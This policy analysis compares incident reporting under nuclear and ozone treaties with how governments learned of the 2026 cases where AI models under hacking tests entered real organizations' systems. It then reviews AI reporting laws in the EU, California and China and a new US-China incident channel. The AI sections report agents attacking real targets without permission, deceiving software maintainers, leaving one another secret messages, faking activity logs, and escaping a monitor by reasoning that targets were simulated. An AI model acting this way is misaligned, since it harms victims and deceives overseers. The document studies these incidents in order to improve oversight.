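In early October 2017, monitoring stations in most European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear reactors. The highest concentrations exceeded 150 millibecquerels per cubic meter of air, too little to harm anyone but far more than normal. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether they knew of a source, and none said it did.

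About 70 experts pooled their data to find the source. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Olivier Masson of France's radiation protection institute led the group, which used data from 176 stations in 29 countries. They published their results in July 2019.

Their raw figures weren't comparable, because some stations changed their air filters daily and others weekly. If a cloud passes in one day and the filter runs for seven, the average reading is only a seventh of the true level on that day. The researchers therefore estimated how long the cloud had stayed over each station and recalculated the concentrations, according to the abstract of their paper, *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. They could then track the cloud's path and, by comparing it with the winds, trace the cloud back to the southern Urals.

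The cloud's composition narrowed the search further. A damaged reactor releases a mixture of radioactive elements, as Chernobyl did, but this cloud contained almost nothing except ruthenium. That suggested a plant that dissolves used fuel to recover materials, as Mayak does. The proportions of different forms of ruthenium showed that the fuel had left its reactor no more than two years earlier, which is unusually recent. Mayak had a reason to process such recently used fuel because it was making a strong radioactive source for a neutrino experiment in Italy. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) describes a failure in that work as the likely cause.

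Mayak and Russian officials deny responsibility. A Russian nuclear safety institute suggested that the ruthenium had come from a satellite burning up in the atmosphere, according to Labroots (2019). Masson's team ruled out both a satellite and a source in Romania, despite high readings there. Russia's own weather service had published very high readings from near Mayak in November 2017. The case against Mayak is strong but circumstantial, since no foreign inspector has examined the plant.

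Even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone. Concentrations abroad were harmless, so the release may not have been "of radiological safety significance" for another state. But the convention also covers releases that "could be" significant, and officials at the site could hardly have been sure on the first day that this one would be harmless abroad.

In 1986 the Soviet Union had a burning reactor, tens of thousands of evacuees and neighboring countries that urgently needed to know whether more fallout was coming. In 2017 the release was over by the time anyone noticed it, nobody abroad needed protection, and no government punished Russia for its denial. Detection was almost certain in both cases, but in the second the penalty P and the reward R were both close to zero, so even a small drawback to reporting outweighed them. Other countries can use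 measurements to work out roughly what happened and where, but a government can keep denying it as long as denial harms it less than admission would.

### Yearly figures under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of these gases and do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. Each party must report each year how much of each controlled gas it produced, imported, exported and destroyed.

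Nearly all of them do, as Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8* and a later count show for the 2024 figures:

| Date of the count | Parties that had reported | Share of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025, a voluntary early date | 74 | 37% |
| 30 September 2025, the deadline | 170 | 86% |
| 31 October 2025 | 194 | 98% |
| Mid-July 2026 | 197 | 99.5% |

All parties to the Montreal Protocol have reported their data on ozone-depleting gases for every year up to 2023, while only about 35% of the Biological Weapons Convention's members met their reporting deadline in 2025. The gap could exist because ozone reporting is legally required, relies largely on customs records and a small number of factories, and rarely touches on national defense. Ozone reporting is slow, however. Countries had 638 days to declare gas that a factory made on 1 January 2024.

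### How the parties chase late and doubtful figures

A secretariat in Nairobi reads states' declarations, and a committee of ten parties follows up on problems. The committee last met in Bangkok in July 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes in unusual detail what happens when someone checks the declarations.

Much of the work is clerical. When the secretariat asked eight parties whether the blank cells in their forms for 2024 meant zero, all eight said yes. Six parties that seemed to have exceeded their limits sent corrected figures. Zambia, for instance, had appeared to be more than 20% over its limit for HFCs because it had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as their ingredients. It checked the new figures against import records from its revenue authority. Under the Biological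 Weapons Convention, an error like Zambia's would stay in the record.

The secretariat can also compare two governments' accounts of the same trade. Exporters named the destination for 99% of the exports they reported for 2024, and the secretariat sent this information to the 161 parties named. Importers named the source for only 72% of imports. When the secretariat offered 71 exporting countries a list of what other countries reported buying from them, 25 wanted to see it. The method catches an undeclared shipment if one of the two governments knows about it, but misses gas that nobody declares or that never leaves the country.

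The secretariat contacts parties that report late, and the annual meeting of the parties then names those that still haven't reported. In November 2025 the meeting declared Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe in non-compliance. All but Armenia had sent their figures by the following July, and these showed that they had kept within their limits. The committee asked Armenia to send its data by mid-September.

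Some governments report breaches that they could have hidden. Israel told the committee that it had used 4.33 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weighted by the harm they do to ozone, against a limit of 1.60, saying it had lifted import limits for defense and hospitals during the war. The committee asked for a plan and invited Israel to present it. A state that expects this sort of response has little to lose by reporting honestly. Israel's use in 2025 was back under the limit.

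The parties treated North Korea more harshly. By its own figures, it exceeded its agreed limits in 2021 and 2023 and the treaty's limit in 2024. In November 2025 the parties suspended trade in HCFCs with it, the first time they had used this measure against anyone. North Korea called the decision unacceptable and said it could not comply without equipment and technology that sanctions had kept it from receiving. The suspension probably had little effect, because no party had reported exporting HCFCs there since 2021. The case still shows a weakness in any system that relies on self-reporting, since a government could have avoided the penalty by reporting lower figures. By July 2026 North Korea had not reported for 2025, but its deadline was still more than two months away.

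The committee depends on cooperation between governments. A dispute over who should represent eastern Europe on it held up the November 2025 annual meeting, according to IISD, and the parties needed an extraordinary meeting in July 2026 to fill the remaining seats. The committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and a secretariat official could not recall it ever having done so.

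### Money from the Multilateral Fund

Richer parties pay into the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra costs that developing countries face in giving up the gases. The Fund also helps pay for the government offices that collect the figures. Its managers use those figures to plan assistance, which is why the parties encourage one another to report by 30 June instead of waiting for the September deadline. A country that wants money for a new refrigerator factory therefore has a direct interest in good data.

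Countries that receive aid send the Fund a separate yearly report on their use of the gases. The Fund's staff compare this report with the declaration under the treaty, though differences in how countries count mixtures of HFCs make this difficult. The online form has reduced errors, and 126 parties used it for their 2024 data.

Money can also distort reports. Each party's limit is a percentage of its baseline, the amount it used in certain past years, so a higher baseline allows it to use more. Five parties asked to change their baselines in 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco had already revised theirs, which put them within their limits. These changes may all be honest corrections, and parties have to justify them with records. But nobody can now measure what a country imported years ago, so the committee has to rely on those records.

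The Fund will be smaller from 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for those years, including $335 million left over from earlier years. That is 41% to 57% of the $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion that the treaty's technical experts had estimated, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports that the previous three-year sum was just under $1 billion, the largest ever.

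### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. By 2010 the Montreal Protocol had banned nearly all production, and governments had reported production close to zero since 2006. In May 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues) showed that emissions had nevertheless risen after 2012.

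They worked from air samples taken at remote sites around the world. The calculation resembles the one that inspectors made for Iraq's growth medium, but it runs on the atmosphere instead of on purchase records. Sunlight high in the atmosphere slowly destroys CFC-11, which lasts about 57.5 years on average. If the total falls more slowly than this process alone would make it fall, someone must be adding more:

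emissions = amount destroyed in a year + change in the total over the year

The change is negative when the total is falling. Rounded figures for 2002 to 2012 show how it works:

| Step | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| CFC-11 in the atmosphere | 6 million tonnes |
| Destroyed each year (6 million ÷ 57.5) | 104,000 tonnes |
| Change in the total each year | −50,000 tonnes |
| Emissions each year | 54,000 tonnes |

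The full model also gave 54,000 tonnes, plus or minus 3,000. Some emissions were expected because old foam in buildings and refrigerators leaks the gas for decades, but they should have been shrinking. Instead, they averaged 67,000 tonnes from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000, plus or minus 5,000.

An error in the 57.5-year lifetime would have little effect on the estimated increase, because it would shift the estimates for both periods by a similar amount. A change in how air moves between the upper and lower atmosphere would matter more. Montzka and colleagues tested this with detailed climate models and concluded that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate, though not zero.

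A second measurement supported them. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere, so higher emissions widen the difference in concentration between north and south. That difference grew by 50%, and in the models it grew only when emissions rose. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, because the share of the gas escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it. Some later research suggests that old foam contributed more than they thought, which would make the unreported production smaller.

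### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The 2018 study found evidence suggesting that the emissions came from eastern Asia. From 2013, autumn air arriving at an observatory in Hawaii contained more CFC-11 whenever it also contained other industrial gases that come largely from that region. This pattern had not appeared before 2013. But Hawaii is too far from eastern Asia for scientists to tell one country's emissions from another's.

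A year later, measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan helped locate the source. The level of CFC-11 jumped when polluted air blew over them, and Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that these jumps grew after 2012. Measurements from stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed signs of declining emissions in those regions. The researchers used weather data to simulate how gas from each area would have reached the Asian stations, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched the measurements. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains that the best match pointed mainly to sources in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

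Emissions from eastern China rose by about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody has located all of the rest. Large parts of the world have no station close enough to detect such a source, so which emissions are known depends partly on where the stations are.

Air samples also could not identify the factories. The *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants by the time of the 2019 study.

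Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) put those from eastern China at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, give or take 1,000, which is no higher than before the increase. The exposure in 2018 may not explain the whole decline. Emissions of chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had started to fall a year or two earlier, so some producers may have already stopped by 2018. China was already tightening enforcement against polluting factories when those emissions started to fall.

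China's government may well have believed its own figures. The producers were breaking Chinese law and had good reason to hide from inspectors, so a national official who added up the legal factories' output would in good faith have reported almost no production. A government that depends on AI developers for information could likewise send a false report without knowing it. This case differs from the ruthenium cloud partly in who was to blame. China could correct the problem by punishing private firms, whereas Russia would have had to admit a failure at a state-owned plant. China had also taken money from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC factories, so it had more to lose by ignoring the evidence.

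### HFC-23 and other gaps that remain

There is now a similar unresolved discrepancy for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. Scientists measure much more of it in the air than governments' reports explain. At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They did not agree on stronger data reporting or on how to run new monitoring stations.

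Reports that correctly state production can also miss large emissions. The treaty allows factories to make banned gases as raw material for other chemicals, and parties reported 2.16 million tonnes of such production for 2024. Planners had assumed that about 0.5% of it escapes. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* summarizes a 2026 study that projects 3.6%. At the 2024 volume, emissions would be roughly 11,000 tonnes at the assumed rate and 78,000 at the projected one.

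Measurement also has to continue for decades to be useful. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. The Multilateral Fund has set aside about $11 million for pilot monitoring projects and three planned stations. Better coverage can help confirm a country's compliance as well as reveal violations. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (2026) used air measurements to show that China had phased out another major CFC.

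### Separating money, follow-up and measurement

The parties introduced aid and the follow-up procedure within a few years of each other, and scientists were measuring the gases throughout. No one has tested the system with one of these three removed, but some comparisons help separate their effects.

Money probably matters more for cutting the gases than for reporting them. Wealthy countries get nothing from the Fund, yet they report at about the same rate as the rest. Of the four parties that the annual meeting named in 2025, all but Iceland were eligible for aid, which is close to the proportion in the treaty as a whole. Four cases are too few to prove anything, and poor countries might report much less often if the Fund did not help pay for their ozone offices. The closest thing to a test is North Korea, which exceeded its limits after it lost its aid but kept reporting its figures for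 several more years.

There is better evidence that follow-up works, though it is still incomplete. Of the 28 parties that missed the September 2025 deadline, 24 reported in the next month, just before the annual meeting could name them, and three more reported later. Some would have reported eventually even without a reminder. The corrections from Zambia and others are stronger evidence, because those governments had no reason to recheck their figures until someone asked.

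Outside measurement seems to have little effect on whether a government files reports, since scientists cannot detect a missing form, but it can test whether the reports are true. China filed its declarations throughout the years when CFC-11 emissions were rising, and neither the Fund nor the committee found the problem in them. Scientists found it by measuring the atmosphere, which took about five years, and their finding led to change because a government with power over the factories acted on it.

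The Fund's reduced budget for 2027 to 2029 may provide a better test of how money affects reporting. If countries that receive aid begin to report later or less carefully while wealthy countries report as before, that would be much stronger evidence than any now available that the Fund supports reporting as well as new factories.

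## How governments learn of AI incidents: the 2026 test break-ins and the reporting laws

Chinese officials may not have known about the illegal CFC-11 production until scientists measured the gas in the air. An AI model that breaks into a computer network leaves nothing similar for foreign scientists to measure, so a government usually has to learn of it from the developer, a testing company or the victim. In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that models under test had entered real organizations' systems. The dates of those discoveries and announcements are some of the best evidence so far of how long the first step in reporting takes.

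### The break-ins and when people learned of them

All the cases happened during tests of how well a model can hack. The tester gives the model a target and a goal, such as retrieving a hidden piece of data, and usually switches off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability. Irregular, an outside testing company, was involved in the tests in which Anthropic's and Google's models entered real systems. Those models had internet access when they should not have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

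| Developer and case | Happened | Noticed | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | June to July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | By 21 July, by Hugging Face (police) | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic: three cases, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | The earliest in April | 24 July | | 30 July |
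| Anthropic: a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | | 9 September |
| Meta: at least one case | | Late July (probably) | | August |
| Google: three cases, involving Gemini | May | Late July | | 18 September |

A blank cell means the date is unknown. Meta's row is the least certain. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular saying that "relevant labs were notified in late July". Those labs presumably included Meta.

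The only entry in the government column comes from a victim. The developers may have briefed officials privately, but Anthropic's July account lists those the company contacted, including Irregular, the three victims and the operators of a public software registry, and mentions no government.

Almost all of Anthropic's delay came from not noticing the cases. It discovered the first three between 85 and 114 days after the earliest of them, depending on which day in April that one happened, and told the public six days later. The fourth case went unnoticed for at least six months. Irregular told Google about the May cases roughly two months after they happened, and Google took at least seven more weeks to confirm them publicly, on the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet "for months",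 but by Irregular's dates Google had known for a little under two months. Google said it had contacted the three companies but not when, so it may have warned them before it confirmed the cases publicly.

### How the developers came to look

Victims were a poor source of warnings. Anthropic could reach two of the three organizations its models had entered, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face did notice, and its announcement on 16 July probably led to most of the other discoveries. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, which led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic found three cases on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular warned other developers at about the same time. In the reporting-choice model, one company's disclosure can make others more likely to discover their own incidents, but the disclosing company doesn't receive that benefit.

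Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access, according to the company's second account, published on 9 September. Anthropic found the missing runs in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent investigation. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

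The search was very thorough, but an AI model did much of the reading. Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught the incidents. One type would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were not real. A developer that searches honestly and reports finding nothing more may therefore still have missed incidents. METR's investigation, which was to run for at least eight weeks, is a partial check on this.

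Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regretted having made "such strong claims" about what Claude believed. The facts in the first account mostly held up. Anthropic says it had limited its early analysis to disclose quickly. A rule that requires a fast report should therefore require the basic facts first and allow the developer to correct the explanation later.

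### The UK institute reports its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside a government ministry, tests developers' models for dangerous capabilities. It had its own incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and tried to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

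AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so none of them escaped from a sealed test. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped the runs within an hour. It published its report on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That was seven days after staff noticed the traffic and at most ten days after the first action.

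The report openly describes the institute's own mistakes. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, had not reconsidered the risk of internet access as models improved, and had set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the site where the agent had submitted the code, and contacted other affected parties. The report doesn't mention warning another government, though GitHub and both developers are American.

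In August AISI could not tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. On 23 October, 87 days after the discovery, AISI (2026) published the results of a longer investigation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. The researchers advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. AISI's early report, much like Anthropic's, was therefore accurate about events but incomplete about causes.

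AISI, a government body, reported on itself quickly and in detail, but the circumstances were unusually favorable to disclosure. Some of the agent's activity was on a public website, where a maintainer had already challenged it, so the incident was likely to be discovered anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted similar incidents within the previous two weeks, which made another admission less embarrassing. Finding such behavior is also AISI's job, so the disclosure partly served to show that the institute was useful. A military laboratory testing a secret model would have none of these reasons to disclose an incident.

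### The reporting laws in December 2026

Companies made most of these disclosures by choice. The European Union, California and China also have rules that require some reports:

| | European Union: AI Act | California: SB 53 | China: generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | A "critical safety incident": certain events that cause injury or catastrophe, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Illegal content or misuse that the provider of a public service detects |
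| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Promptly" |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The competent authorities |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service, with penalties under other laws where they apply |
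| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Officials must protect commercial secrets |
| Passing reports on | May share with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | May share with state bodies and the federal government | No provision for sharing abroad |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary and explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Under its timetable, summarized in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a developer follows its first report with updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The developer must report the cause and the chain of events, and keep the records for at least five years. This timetable fits the experience of Anthropic and AISI, whose understanding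 of what happened kept changing for weeks. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to its models in Europe.

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The office did so because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story. In this case, the power to ask questions matters as much as the duty to report, because the office already knew about the incidents and needed the details.

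In California, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) reviews the reports and the attorney general enforces the law, *SB 53*. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a company's rivals and customers can't obtain them that way. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. In treaty terms, these summaries are declarations and incident reports are notifications.

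New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a critical safety incident the same way as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report one to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

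China required reporting before any of them did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists two sets of rules from 2023, one on generative AI services and one on synthetic media such as deepfakes. They mainly concern illegal content and misuse by customers. The generative AI measures also exclude models that a developer has not offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not normally cover a test of an unreleased model. Since November 2025, a separate regulation has required network operators in China to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but it is aimed at organizations whose own networks suffer the incident. A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position might have to report under it, but the developer of the attacking model might not.

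### Would anyone have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest that its models had attacked Hugging Face. If each set of rules had applied from that day, the results would be:

| Rules | Report due by | Did OpenAI have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (five days for a serious cybersecurity breach) | 26 July | Disputed |
| California | 5 August | No, according to the emergency office |
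| New York | 24 July | No, not yet in force |
| China | "Promptly" | Probably not, because the test was not a public service in China |

The European dispute is about how serious an incident must be to be reportable. The code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, so the attack must qualify on other grounds, such as serious harm to property. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers contest the Act's reach.

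OpenAI has not reported incidents consistently. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the company filed under the Act. But in September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Because the reporting threshold is unclear, a company can decide whether to file based on whether it wants to look cooperative.

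California's threshold is clearer but very high. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the law's four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused no such harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

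Arnold and Llerena thought the first two elements arguable and the last the hardest to meet. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 10 August an official from the emergency office told state lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation that found agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Those findings make the case for deception much stronger, but the state had given its answer before they were public. A developer would face the same difficulty, because it may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report.

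The deadline's starting date is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack. If those first signs had counted as discovery, California's 15 days would have ended by mid-June, but the signs may not have amounted to an incident. When a deadline runs from discovery, the developer has some freedom to decide when it has discovered something, as health ministries do under the outbreak rules.

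A broader 15-day rule would have affected Google most, requiring it to report its three cases by about mid-August, more than a month before it confirmed them. Anthropic announced its first three cases well within 15 days. No reporting deadline would have shortened the months before either company knew about its cases.

### What other industries do

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It covers who reports, to whom, how far reporting is compulsory and how much anonymity is allowed. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond the kind of independent database that volunteers now run for AI. The study describes common practice and doesn't measure how much each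 feature improves safety, so it is better evidence of what regulators have found workable than of what causes honest reporting.

Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems both help people learn from mistakes and help a regulator hold companies responsible, because people who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer what went wrong. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. In AI, for example, employees could send confidential reports to a body that studies safety, while victims and the public report to a regulator that can investigate.

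Aviation shows how anonymity and immunity can work together. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report their own errors, but many distrusted the agency because it could also punish them. The next year it handed the program to NASA, which removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

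This would be harder to copy for AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of a model's abilities may identify its maker even if the report doesn't name it. Immunity would also protect a large company rather than an individual pilot, and people the company harmed might object. A narrower immunity might be acceptable, where regulators don't fine a developer for an incident it reports promptly but victims can still sue.

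Voluntary reporting can also be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that people reported 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft to the FAA under a mostly voluntary system. But pilots don't lose their licenses for hitting a bird, so reporting carries almost no risk for them. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what companies do when a report would expose their own carelessness.

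The same research supports collecting reports from several kinds of people. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the wildlife database and added details to another 7%. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers. For the 2026 break-ins, the equivalents would be testing companies such as Irregular, software hosts such as GitHub, and victims. Irregular knew about Google's cases in July, so a government could have learned of them without waiting for Google if testing companies had been required to report.

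### Voluntary or mandatory reports

Supporters of mandatory reporting point out that voluntary disclosure puts the more open companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over an attack that the company admitted to. Google waited to disclose until a newspaper had the story, and by then several rivals had already taken most of the criticism.

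Companies that volunteer information can also choose what to leave out. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. In September Reuters tied OpenAI to a May incident, involving a German website, that the company had not disclosed. An authority with the power to demand records could have decided for itself what to examine.

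But the disclosures of 2026 also support the case for voluntary reporting. Anthropic published a long account of each of its first three cases, released a transcript of the most serious one and gave METR access to staff and records. California's law requires little more than the date and a short description, and a company that fears penalties may let its lawyers write only that. Too many minor reports could also overwhelm a small office. A spokesperson for California's emergency office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

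Mandatory reporting rules can even discourage developers from looking for incidents, because a company that never reviews its test records has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this risk and propose minimum standards for risk assessments, so that developers can't avoid the duty to report by doing fewer or weaker ones. They would also make reporting easier by letting developers send a short notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards, and cover less urgent events in periodic reports. In return, the law would cover more incidents, including serious security failures that harmed no one.

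The two sides are closer than they were. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposals included monitoring models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), which could shorten the long delays before incidents are discovered. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want a general rule, which would make its rivals disclose too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the California law, warns that governments can entrench ineffective rules by acting too early, but still concludes that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

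The evidence favors a short, mandatory first notice followed by a fuller investigation. The threshold for reporting should be low, and the incident itself should carry no penalty. Google's silence is a reason not to leave the first notice to a company's judgment, and given Anthropic's and AISI's revisions, a complete explanation should not be required within days. No government has tried this combination for AI, and it would still depend on developers checking their own tests.

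### Passing the report to another government

Even a perfect report to a national authority may never reach other governments. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which allows but doesn't require the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators once they have signed a confidentiality agreement. California's law, as CounselStack reproduces it, lets officials send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

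Suppose a Californian developer's model disrupts a hospital in Brazil without putting anyone's life in imminent danger. If the incident meets the state's reporting threshold, the developer has 15 days to tell California's emergency office. That office may then tell the federal government, which may tell Brazil's, but the California law requires neither step. Brazil's government would probably hear sooner from the hospital or from the developer's website, which is where most governments presumably learned of the 2026 break-ins. Any firmer commitment to notify other countries has to come from an agreement between governments, such as the one behind the new US-China channel.

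## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government announced the agreement in a single sentence, and neither announcement requires anyone to send a warning.

### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

The talks began with the risk from non-state actors, such as criminal groups. While President Donald Trump was visiting Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep such actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Governments could follow such a protocol without disclosing their own AI incidents.

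The United States proposed AI incident warnings to China on 20 September, four days before Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House. After talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters about a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). China's state news agency said only that the two sides had discussed AI. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

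It had accepted by the end of the week. The White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China published its own list of outcomes on 26 September. These official texts show that the two governments had already agreed to the channel, although an Axios interview published on 3 October still refers to a plan to propose it.

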